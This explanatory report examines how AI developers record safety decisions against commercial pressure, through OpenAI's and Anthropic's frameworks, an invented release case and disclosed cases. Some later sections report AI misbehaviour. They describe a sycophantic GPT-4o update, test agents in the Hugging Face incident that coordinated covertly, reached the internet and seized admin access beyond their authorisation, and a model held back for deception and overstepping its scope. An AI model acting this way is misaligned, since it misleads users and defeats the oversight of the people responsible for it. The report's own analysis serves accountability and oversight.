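# Internal decision records showing safety weighed against commercial pressure at AI developers

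## What a safety decision record is and who writes one at an AI company

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, regularly have to decide whether a new model is safe enough to keep training, use inside the company or release to customers. Many of them have published a safety framework, a policy for assessing severe risks from their models and deciding how to respond. The people who apply that policy work under commercial pressure, because a delay can reduce revenue, send customers to a competitor, disrupt a planned launch or disappoint investors. Outsiders can seldom see how a company weighed safety against this pressure in a particular case, because the relevant memos, committee papers and board minutes are almost all private. The public has to rely on policies, company announcements, court exhibits and insiders' accounts.

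A decision record sets out what a company decided, who decided it, what evidence they used, which alternatives they considered and why they chose as they did. The record can be spread across several files, such as a memo, a set of minutes and an email thread, as long as they can all be found.

### Policy, test result and decision

Two other kinds of document are easy to mistake for a decision record, and events at OpenAI in August 2026 show the difference. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which a model crosses if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. If a model reaches that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This rule is a policy, which OpenAI wrote more than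 a year before it had a model to apply it to.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, based on a test result from 7 August 2026, the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September the company had gathered more evidence and concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

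OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes what OpenAI chose to do, which neither of the other documents does. The company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. It cited the Astra finding and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Some Astra training continued under stricter controls. The post mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure, and it doesn't mention any rejected alternatives or disagreement or name the person who decided. OpenAI's rule was to halt until it had specified a Critical standard, yet some training continued, so someone presumably judged the new controls good enough. A decision record would show who made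 that judgment, when and on what grounds.

A safety case is closer to a decision record. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting, and treats it as a way to inform a decision. Anthropic writes a similar document called a risk report. The August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) argues from numbered claims, such as that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and includes a list of limitations. Such an argument would look the same whether an executive accepted it, rejected it, or accepted it while worrying mostly about a launch date.

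### From the testing team to the board

OpenAI has published its chain of decision in some detail, so a release there is a convenient one to follow.

The record begins with the people who test the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, they run automated tests with pass marks set in advance and compile the results, with anything that affects their interpretation, into a Capabilities Report. If the model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, a Safeguards Report then sets out the measures meant to block each route to severe harm, how well they work, what risk remains and where the information is weak. The test logs and drafts behind both reports matter to anyone who later wants to check the summaries against the data. The staffing of this step changed in July 2026, when OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team that owned the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting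 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company described the move as streamlining ahead of a possible stock market listing.

The reports go to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. Its review could produce an agenda, minutes and a written recommendation with reasons. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, so commercial considerations can enter at this stage without anyone mentioning money. The group's chair can settle a question for the whole group, so a recommendation may look unanimous when it was not, and only minutes or a dissenting note would show the disagreement.

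At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates then makes the go or no-go decision and accepts whatever risk remains. This person can act without the advisory group. They also weigh the safety findings against the revenue forecast, and may record the decision in a signed memo, in a two-line email or not at all. In the framework, OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's "decision and reasoning" and to publish its reasons for major releases, but it does not promise to keep an internal record of the executive's own reasoning.

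The last step is the board safety committee, a group of directors who oversee safety decisions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision. This step would produce briefing slides and minutes. When OpenAI made the committee independent, it said company leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The minutes are therefore good evidence of what management told the directors, but weaker evidence of what management knew.

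Other developers arrange the chain differently. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz identifies veto points at Anthropic for the chief executive, another senior officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also required itself to brief the trust regularly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 90% for having a management-level risk committee and 0% for naming an owner for each risk. Such a company might keep careful minutes without any individual taking responsibility for the decisions in them.

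### What a full record contains

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the justification of a release as documenting and validating the reasons for going ahead, given the results of the risk evaluation. A company could do all of that and never mention revenue. To show that it weighed safety against commercial pressure, a record has to contain both, along with enough detail for a reader to follow the choice between them:

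- The options, including at least one slower or narrower release that the company could really have chosen.
- The risk evidence and its uncertainty, including what the tests could not measure. OpenAI, for instance, treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.
- The cost of delay, as a figure or a range, with the name of the team that estimated it.
- Dissent: who disagreed, on what grounds, and what answer they got.
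- The decider, by name, and the date.
- The reasons why the chosen option beat the others.
- The conditions on which the approval depends. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, the company undertakes to document foreseeable conditions under which its justification "may no longer hold".
- The follow-up: tasks, owners, deadlines and a later entry showing whether anyone did them.

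Safety files probably lack the cost of delay more often than any other item, since the people who write safety reports do not usually prepare sales forecasts. Without it, a reader can see that the company considered risk but not what it weighed the risk against.

### An invented release

The following case and its numbers are invented. A developer plans to release a model on 1 June. Its safeguards block 96% of harmful requests in testing, against a target of 99%. Engineers think they can reach the target in three weeks, and the finance team estimates that the delay would cost $40 million. On 28 May the chief executive approves the release. The table shows two ways of recording that decision.

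| | Bare approval | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Options | None | Release to everyone on 1 June; hold for three weeks; release on 1 June to vetted business customers only |
| Risk evidence | "Safety review complete" | Safeguards blocked 960 of 1,000 harmful test requests. Few of the requests were in languages other than English. Staff expect 30,000 harmful requests in the first three weeks, of which about 1,200 would get through |
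| Cost of delay | None | $40 million (finance team; range $25 million to $55 million) |
| Dissent | None | Advisory group voted 4 to 1 for the three-week hold; head of safeguards objected in writing |
| Decider | None | Chief executive, 28 May |
| Reasons | None | A rival launches on 8 June; extra monitoring should catch the worst misuse |
| Conditions | None | Withdraw the model if more than 500 harmful requests get through in any week |
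| Follow-up | "Approved for release 1 June" | Improved safeguards by 22 June; head of safeguards retests and reports to the board committee by 30 June |

A later reader of the bare approval learns that the company approved the release and that some kind of review had finished. Both are true, but the reader cannot tell that the safeguards missed their target or whether the chief executive knew.

The full record is less comfortable for the company but far more useful. It shows that the chief executive received the evidence and weighed the safety experts' advice to wait, but overruled them because of a competitor.

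A reader can also test the reasoning. The shortfall of three percentage points means that four times as many harmful requests get through as the target allows (4% instead of 1%). Chance does not explain the shortfall, because with 1,000 test requests the range of sampling error is roughly 95% to 97%, well below the 99% target. A three-week hold would have cost $40 million and prevented about 1,200 harmful answers, so the chief executive in effect declined to pay about $33,000 to prevent each one. Readers can then debate whether that was reasonable, which depends on what the answers were. Most might be harmless in practice and one might help someone build a weapon, a difference that the average price doesn't show.

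### When the record was made

If the same company had written the full version in September, after a reporter called, it would be weaker evidence, even if the wording were identical. By then the writers would know how the release had turned out, some would have reputations to protect, and they might have reduced the head of safeguards' objection to "a range of views". A contemporaneous record, written when the company makes the decision, preserves what people knew and thought before anyone could see the result. A retrospective account can still be honest, and it may explain things nobody wrote down at the time, but it needs support from older evidence.

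Most of what the public knows about real decisions comes from accounts given afterwards. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), collects two explanations that OpenAI's leaders gave later. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and pressed on with tasks without asking the user's permission. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the cancellation on CNBC as the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. Both explanations can be true, but Jain's describes safety evidence stopping a launch, while Altman's could describe any company shelving a weak product. It is hard to judge from interviews how much each reason counted, though a memo from the day of the decision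 might settle it.

### Four questions to put to the evidence

In the invented case, the approval itself might be the only record. Nobody may have weighed the risk, or people may have weighed it carefully in a meeting and written nothing down, perhaps because lawyers advised them not to. An outsider can't tell which happened, so a missing record is weak evidence that nobody discussed the risk.

The chain of decision helps a reader judge whether the record is complete, because it shows which documents to expect. If the advisory group met, there should be a recommendation. If the cost of delay came up, someone in finance probably has a spreadsheet. A company that releases the test results but withholds the 4 to 1 vote misleads its readers, even though the documents it released are accurate.

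To test whether the record is truthful, a reader can check the figure of 960 blocked requests against the test logs, and the $40 million against forecasts that the finance team made for other purposes. Both checks need access to private material. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", and calls for auditors to examine how companies make safety decisions, with access to governance records and staff interviews.

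The hardest of the four questions is whether the reasoning in the record drove the decision or justified it afterwards, since a complete and accurate memo can still be a rationalisation. Dates are some help. If the invented company signed contracts with its launch partners on 20 May and the advisory group first met on the 27th, the company may have made its choice before the weighing began. Its later conduct is probably better evidence. If 700 harmful requests got through in the second week of June and the model stayed on sale, the limit of 500 was never a real condition of the approval the chief executive signed on 28 May.

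## What published safety policies promise to write down

Safety frameworks are public, so they are the easiest place to learn which records a developer intends to keep. OpenAI has two. The *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 is OpenAI's own policy on the most severe risks, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. When it published the second, OpenAI (2026) said the first was still the foundation of its approach. Anthropic has one main policy, which it rewrote in February 2026 and had amended four times by July, when it issued *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

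| | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Capabilities Report for each model in scope; Safeguards Report if the model needs safeguards | Model report; written justification for accepting the risk | Risk report every three to six months; separate analysis of markedly more capable models |
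| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | As in the *Preparedness Framework* | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Reasons | The advisory group's decision and reasoning | Why the risk is acceptable, and what could change that | Whether and why the benefits justify the risks |
| Dissent | No stated duty to record it | No stated duty to record it | Staff feedback on the risk report goes to the deciders, the board and the trust |
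| What must reach the board | No fixed set of papers, though its committee can demand them | Material changes to the framework | Approved risk reports, the resulting decisions and staff feedback; quarterly news of alleged breaches |
| Publication | Test results and reasons for major releases, with possible redactions | Details of risk assessments at launch; framework changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Risk reports, with a notice of each redaction |

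### OpenAI's two frameworks

The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to write a Capabilities Report only for models within the policy's scope. These include every frontier model it plans to release, and agents it uses only internally if they are a substantial advance. A minor update counts only if its capabilities rise unexpectedly. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model is in scope. OpenAI's general promise to document the group's decisions seems to cover these rulings, though OpenAI doesn't mention them separately.

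The file on a new release may also be thin for an innocent reason, because OpenAI expects most releases to reuse safeguards it built and tested for earlier ones. A later reader might then have to consult a Safeguards Report about a different model. For each safeguard, staff must choose a way to measure how well it works and a pass mark, like the 99% target in the invented case, but the framework contains no minimum pass mark. A critique called *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the new version's clearer structure but said it lacks any stated level of assurance for safeguards, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

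OpenAI makes no promise to record dissent within the advisory group. The company's leaders appoint the group's members and chair for renewable one-year terms, so a member who objects to a launch depends on the people who want it for reappointment. The policy partly makes up for this by letting any employee request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for very sensitive information. An employee who reads that the group advised a delay, and then sees the model go on sale, knows that someone overruled the advice.

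OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release. Under the framework, it will also publish the reasoning behind a major release and any other decisive context about the model's "development or capabilities". A competitor's launch date falls under neither development nor capabilities, so OpenAI could publish everything it has promised and leave out the commercial reason for going ahead.

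The *Frontier Governance Framework* is a legal compliance document, but in some ways it covers more than the *Preparedness Framework*. It applies to risks of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* applies to risks of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also covers harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, which Fortune reported in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

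In this document, OpenAI says it prepares a written justification for accepting a model's remaining risk, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group and, where available, outside experts. This is the nearest thing to a decision record in either OpenAI document, because it has to explain why the risk is acceptable. It doesn't have to include rejected options, the cost of delay or the name of the person who accepted the risk, and OpenAI does not promise to publish it. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the model report. It can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, so the written assessment of a model still in use could become outdated when releases are frequent.

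A new version of the *Preparedness Framework* may change some of this. OpenAI committed to reviewing the policy at least once a year, and wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the policy before any model reached a Critical level. The Next Web has since reported that OpenAI is rewriting it. The date of the new version will matter because Astra has already reached that level.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

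Anthropic's earlier, simpler rule appeared in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The company would pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended that commitment. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic also turned some of its stricter requirements, such as a very high standard of protection against theft of its models, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow these on its own. GovAI adds that the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

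Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change openly if it was not going to keep its promises. But he objects that people had relied on those promises when making their own decisions, and that breaking them makes it harder for other companies and governments to trust future ones.

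Anthropic's policy still requires delay in some cases, depending on what competitors do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it must hold back until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must at least match their level of protection before going ahead. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. The policy does not specifically require Anthropic to record how it reached that judgment, so it could consider a delay and rule it out without leaving a record.

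Anthropic also kept the right to pause whenever it chooses. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced this in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and presented it as voluntary. Under the old policy, an outsider who knew the test results and the state of the safeguards could have worked out whether Anthropic was obliged to stop. The outsider now has to judge an argument instead, so the quality of the written reasoning matters more.

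### What a risk report has to contain

The rewrite's main addition to the record is the risk report. Every three to six months, Anthropic must describe the threats it considered, its evidence about each model in scope, the protections in place and the remaining risk. It must then explain whether, and why, the benefits justify that risk. This comes closer to weighing benefits against risk than OpenAI's test of whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. But the benefits Anthropic has in mind are benefits to the world, so a complete risk report could omit revenue forecasts and launch dates.

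Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it. Anthropic doesn't promise to write notes of these reviews, which might show a safety concern alongside a sum of money.

Anthropic does not publish a risk report with each model, which makes it harder to get a contemporaneous record of its decisions. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and it has 30 days to publish one for an internal model that poses significantly greater risks. If it starts using a model internally between reports, the next report must explain how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable, so the company that made the choice writes the account afterwards. The August 2026 report includes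 a section on Anthropic's review process before internal deployment, so such accounts may draw on earlier documents, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish them.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in preserving disagreement. Staff look for weak methods and missing evidence in a draft risk report, and their comments go with it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. After approving the report, those two must promptly send it, their decisions and the staff comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Directors can therefore see criticism that management did not accept, though normally after the decision. The comments are about the quality of the risk assessment, so an employee who thought the assessment was sound but the launch was a mistake has no obvious place in this process to say so.

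At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and the public version marks where Anthropic has removed something. If the report covers a "highly capable" model and the redactions prevent a reader from judging the report's conclusions, Anthropic must also send it to an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company. The reviewer comments publicly on the report's reasoning and on whether the redactions were fair.

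It is unclear whether the duty to seek outside review now applies. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research, and one way to meet the threshold is for the company to expect AI to double the rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told the US securities regulator on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Both statements can be true, but the duty depends on the models in the report. Anthropic has already allowed some review of this kind. The independent evaluator METR read a private version of the August report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), though Anthropic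 kept the right to redact non-public information from the review.

### Marginal-risk clauses

Safety frameworks mostly don't mention commercial pressure, but marginal-risk clauses explicitly address competition. The simplest of these clauses lets a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a comparable model without them. OpenAI's clause applies when another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards than OpenAI's. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

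Anthropic's version is broader because it does not depend on a particular competitor's release. It applies when the company believes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly because its systems add relatively little to the risk that others already create. The risk report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and list what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report. The policy does not specify who decides whether the role is major, and the executives who want to proceed would have an interest in calling it minor.

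Anthropic asks for a fuller record than OpenAI does, and for approval from people outside management. OpenAI's promise to announce any use of its clause is also valuable, because outsiders would learn that a decision had been made and know to look for the records. However, OpenAI also tells its advisory group to consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when judging whether safeguards are good enough in an ordinary case. The group might accept weaker safeguards on those grounds without anyone invoking the clause or announcing anything, and only its documented reasoning would show that competitors had affected the result.

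The case for these clauses is partly that filters that block dangerous requests also block some legitimate ones, such as a biologist's question about a virus. If anyone can get the dangerous answer from a rival product, a strict developer inconveniences the biologist and protects almost nobody. A company under pressure may also relax its safeguards whether or not it has a written clause, but the clause at least obliges it to give reasons.

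The argument against this rule is that each company can follow it while the industry as a whole becomes less safe. Suppose, to use invented figures, that developers A and B each block 99% of harmful requests, and C releases a comparable model that blocks 80%. A can argue that people with bad intentions will use C, and reduce its own rate to 85%, which is still more protective than C's. B can then do the same. Both now let through fifteen times as many harmful requests, and the least careful company has in effect set the standard for all three. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* similarly warns that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken collectively. OpenAI doesn't say whether it would restore its stricter safeguards if the competitor withdrew its model.

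Much of the disagreement is about whether a second poorly protected model adds danger. It may add very little when the risk comes from a simple piece of information, since a person needs to find that information only once. It adds more if it is more reliable, gives more people access or can finish a task that the first model cannot. Developers also know little about one another's safeguards, and OpenAI's advisory group relies on public evidence about them. A good record of a marginal-risk decision would therefore include the tests that the company ran on the competitor's model. Neither company explicitly requires such tests.

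### How the other developers score

In the same December 2025 study, researchers at SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check them. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

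The gap between best practice and the typical company was widest in governance, the part of the study closest to record-keeping. A company that combined the best practices would have scored 75% in governance, against a median of 20%. The researchers suggest that governance rules may be easier to improve than risk analysis because other industries have already worked them out.

Internal auditors would be well placed to check whether a promised memo exists, but seven of the twelve developers scored 0% for involving them. Few companies had an executive in charge of risk either, and the median score for this was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati AI company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role.

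The wording of many frameworks would make a breach hard to prove even with good records. Most of the twelve developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. If a company promises only that it may consider a pause, records that never mention a pause are consistent with that promise.

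These scores describe the frameworks as of 2025. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that scored 34%, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* did not yet exist, and the other developers may also have revised their frameworks. The researchers scored only whether a commitment was present, not its quality. Other exercises have different aims. METR has described the elements that frameworks have in common without scoring them, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index rates companies in six areas using 33 indicators, many of them unrelated to frameworks.

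### Whether companies keep these promises

A framework is evidence that a company intends to keep records, but it doesn't show that the records exist, a limitation the SaferAI study acknowledges. A company with a vague policy may keep careful minutes, and one with a detailed policy may fall behind on its records. Published documents confirm only their own existence. The August 2026 risk report shows that Anthropic wrote a report it had promised, but the staff comments that should have gone to the board with it are private.

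Anthropic's safety policy also requires the company to document and investigate any staff report that it has broken the policy, and to update the board quarterly, including on reports it did not uphold. About once a year, the company must commission an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewer does not assess whether the resulting decisions were good, and Anthropic does not promise to publish the findings.

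In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its first year under its safety policy and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one area, the tests had not been designed to provide the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic said that an internal Capability Report disclosed the weak techniques. This is evidence, though only from the company itself, that staff had recorded a problem in the document meant for it. Anthropic judged that none of the lapses had posed more than minimal risk, and concluded that it needed a better way to track compliance and more flexible rules. Its new policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

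## What companies have disclosed about particular decisions

Developers occasionally publish accounts of particular decisions, such as why they released a model and then withdrew it. These accounts go further than policies because they describe what staff knew and did, and readers can hold the company to what it has said. However, the company writes them after the fact and chooses what to include. Readers can compare an account with the eight items of a full record (options, risk evidence, cost of delay, dissent, decider, reasons, conditions and follow-up) to help identify what the company left out.

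### The over-agreeable GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, called the company's short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, "relatively thin". On 2 May OpenAI published a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which Willison compared to a good outage postmortem, the report that engineers write after a system fails.

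Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. The company had also run an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users, and the group seemed to like it. But some of the expert staff who try out each model by hand had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while.

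OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users had responded well, and now says this was "the wrong call". The testers' doubts had little formal weight. The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination (making things up) more to track progress than to stop a release. After withdrawing the update, it promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good.

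The testers' doubts are the most valuable part of this account, since companies rarely publish internal warnings that they overrode, and OpenAI had little to gain from inventing them. But OpenAI only paraphrases them, and does not say how many testers were uneasy or whether any of them recommended waiting. The phrase "slightly off" also makes the mistake easier to forgive than a blunt warning would. Only the testers' own notes could show whether any of them wrote such a warning.

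OpenAI does not mention revenue or competitors, or say who made the decision. Commercial considerations may still have influenced the decision through the measurements OpenAI used. The A/B tests that helped justify the release track ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and a company that sells a chatbot wants people to like it and use it often. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to OpenAI's training signals, and the company thinks this made the model more agreeable.

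OpenAI's account also covers only two options, launching the update or withholding it. The company could presumably have extended the A/B test or offered the update only to volunteers. After withdrawing the update, it proposed a volunteer phase for some future launches, but it is unknown whether anyone suggested one in April.

### The tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July, it promised a technical report and a review overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. AI executives soon demanded more details, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating. On 26 August, OpenAI published the technical report and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident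 and the road ahead* (2026).

Both documents are mainly about the models, but they also contain a partial record of what people noticed and decided:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an AI agent, a model working through a task on its own, using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** Responders traced a security alert to a cybersecurity test and found that agents were using the message board. On-call staff advised that stopping the test "was not required".
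- **5 July:** After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. They took it offline and began repairs.
- **7 July:** Cybersecurity tests resumed.
- **11 to 13 July:** The agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **19 July:** Another alert led staff to begin stopping the test. They connected it to the break-in the next day.

OpenAI says in the technical report that when the tests resumed, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Yet responders had identified the board on 27 June, eight days before the leaders dealt with the outage. The file on the June alert could show whether the responders failed to write down what they found or the leaders failed to read it.

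The advice of 27 June is much like the bare approval in the invented release. OpenAI reports the conclusion but gives no reason or evidence for it and doesn't name anyone who accepted it. It also doesn't say what would have been lost by halting the test. The on-call staff may have been under pressure to keep the test running, or may have misjudged an unfamiliar problem.

More is known about the decision to resume testing on 7 July, because OpenAI lists the repairs made beforehand. Staff apparently treated the episode as a set of security flaws and thought they had fixed them. According to the technical report, a rebuilt version of the affected system was running by 6 July, but the blog post's timeline lists the rebuild under 8 July, a day after testing resumed. The later date may only mark the end of the work. A log kept at the time would settle the order of events and should also show who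 approved the restart.

OpenAI also had to decide how closely to watch these tests. It switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. That reasonably explains removing filters that block hacking, but not leaving out its monitoring of the models' written reasoning, which it already used on most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company now says it is putting significantly more computing power into such monitoring, so cost may have been a reason for leaving it out. Neither the post nor the report includes a record of that decision.

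OpenAI accepts more blame in the blog post than in the technical report published the same day. It writes in the post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", and in the report that they "could have". The June advice takes up a single sentence in the technical report and does not appear in the table of key events at the end of that report or in the blog post's timeline.

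OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it, which suggests the old rules were unclear. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was real, so this rule would have required a pause if the alert had fallen into that category.

Outsiders checked only part of this history. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine the events of 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The two groups talked to OpenAI staff and received about 1,300 records of what the agents had done. The period suited a study of the agents' behaviour, but it began on the day the tests resumed, so it excluded the sighting in May, the advice in June and the response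 to the outage. The public has only OpenAI's account of those events. The company says it is still reviewing how staff handled the early signs.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026. In the company's public statement, Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its task and its authorisation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model also fell short in how it told users what kind of work it had done.

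Jain added that there was a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and "avoiding laziness", where laziness means a tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Customers presumably value that, since an agent that gives up halfway leaves them to finish the job. OpenAI was therefore holding back a model that had improved in a commercially useful way, and its head of safety systems openly acknowledged this.

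But Jain was describing a tension between two qualities of the model. Whoever made the decision also had to compare releasing it on time with releasing it later, and OpenAI did not say what the delay would cost. It also did not say what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended or who made the decision, though under its own policy the chief executive or a delegate should have made it.

Jain described OpenAI's bar for safety as "extremely high" without giving a test score or a pass mark. A reader cannot tell whether the model narrowly missed a strict standard or clearly failed a modest one, and the two cases would imply very different things about how much commercial loss the company will accept for safety. News reports also left unclear how final the decision was. CBS News reported that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model, while Beaumont's Associated Press story, *OpenAI delays new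 AI model over security concerns*, described a delay.

OpenAI had other reasons to appear careful at the time. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement, and Sam Altman had joined calls for the industry to slow down. But the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story, so OpenAI may not have chosen the timing. Dated test results from before that week would be good evidence that the model's behaviour led to the decision.

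### How Anthropic argues for going ahead

Anthropic's risk reports are different because they appear on a schedule and cover the whole company. The first, a pilot (Anthropic, 2025), covered only the risk that a model's autonomous actions would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk very low but "not completely negligible".

The first full report, in February 2026, ran to more than 100 pages and covered four threats. Anthropic rated two of them "very low but not negligible": sabotage by its own models, and the use of its models to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk from new kinds of weapons as low, "but with substantial uncertainty", and the risk from automated research as very low.

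The argument for going ahead starts from these ratings. Anthropic then cautions that its work may speed up other developers with weaker safeguards, who might copy its models' outputs or learn from its methods. Its commercial success might also attract more investment to the industry. Anthropic does not know whether faster progress would raise or lower the overall risk, and mentions preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian states as one possible advantage.

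Anthropic then says that remaining one of the leading developers lets it support valuable uses of AI, develop affordable safety methods that competitors might adopt, and advise governments with more authority. Its examples include research tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days and discounts of 70% to 75% for nonprofits. It concludes that its continued development and deployment "pass a societal cost-benefit test".

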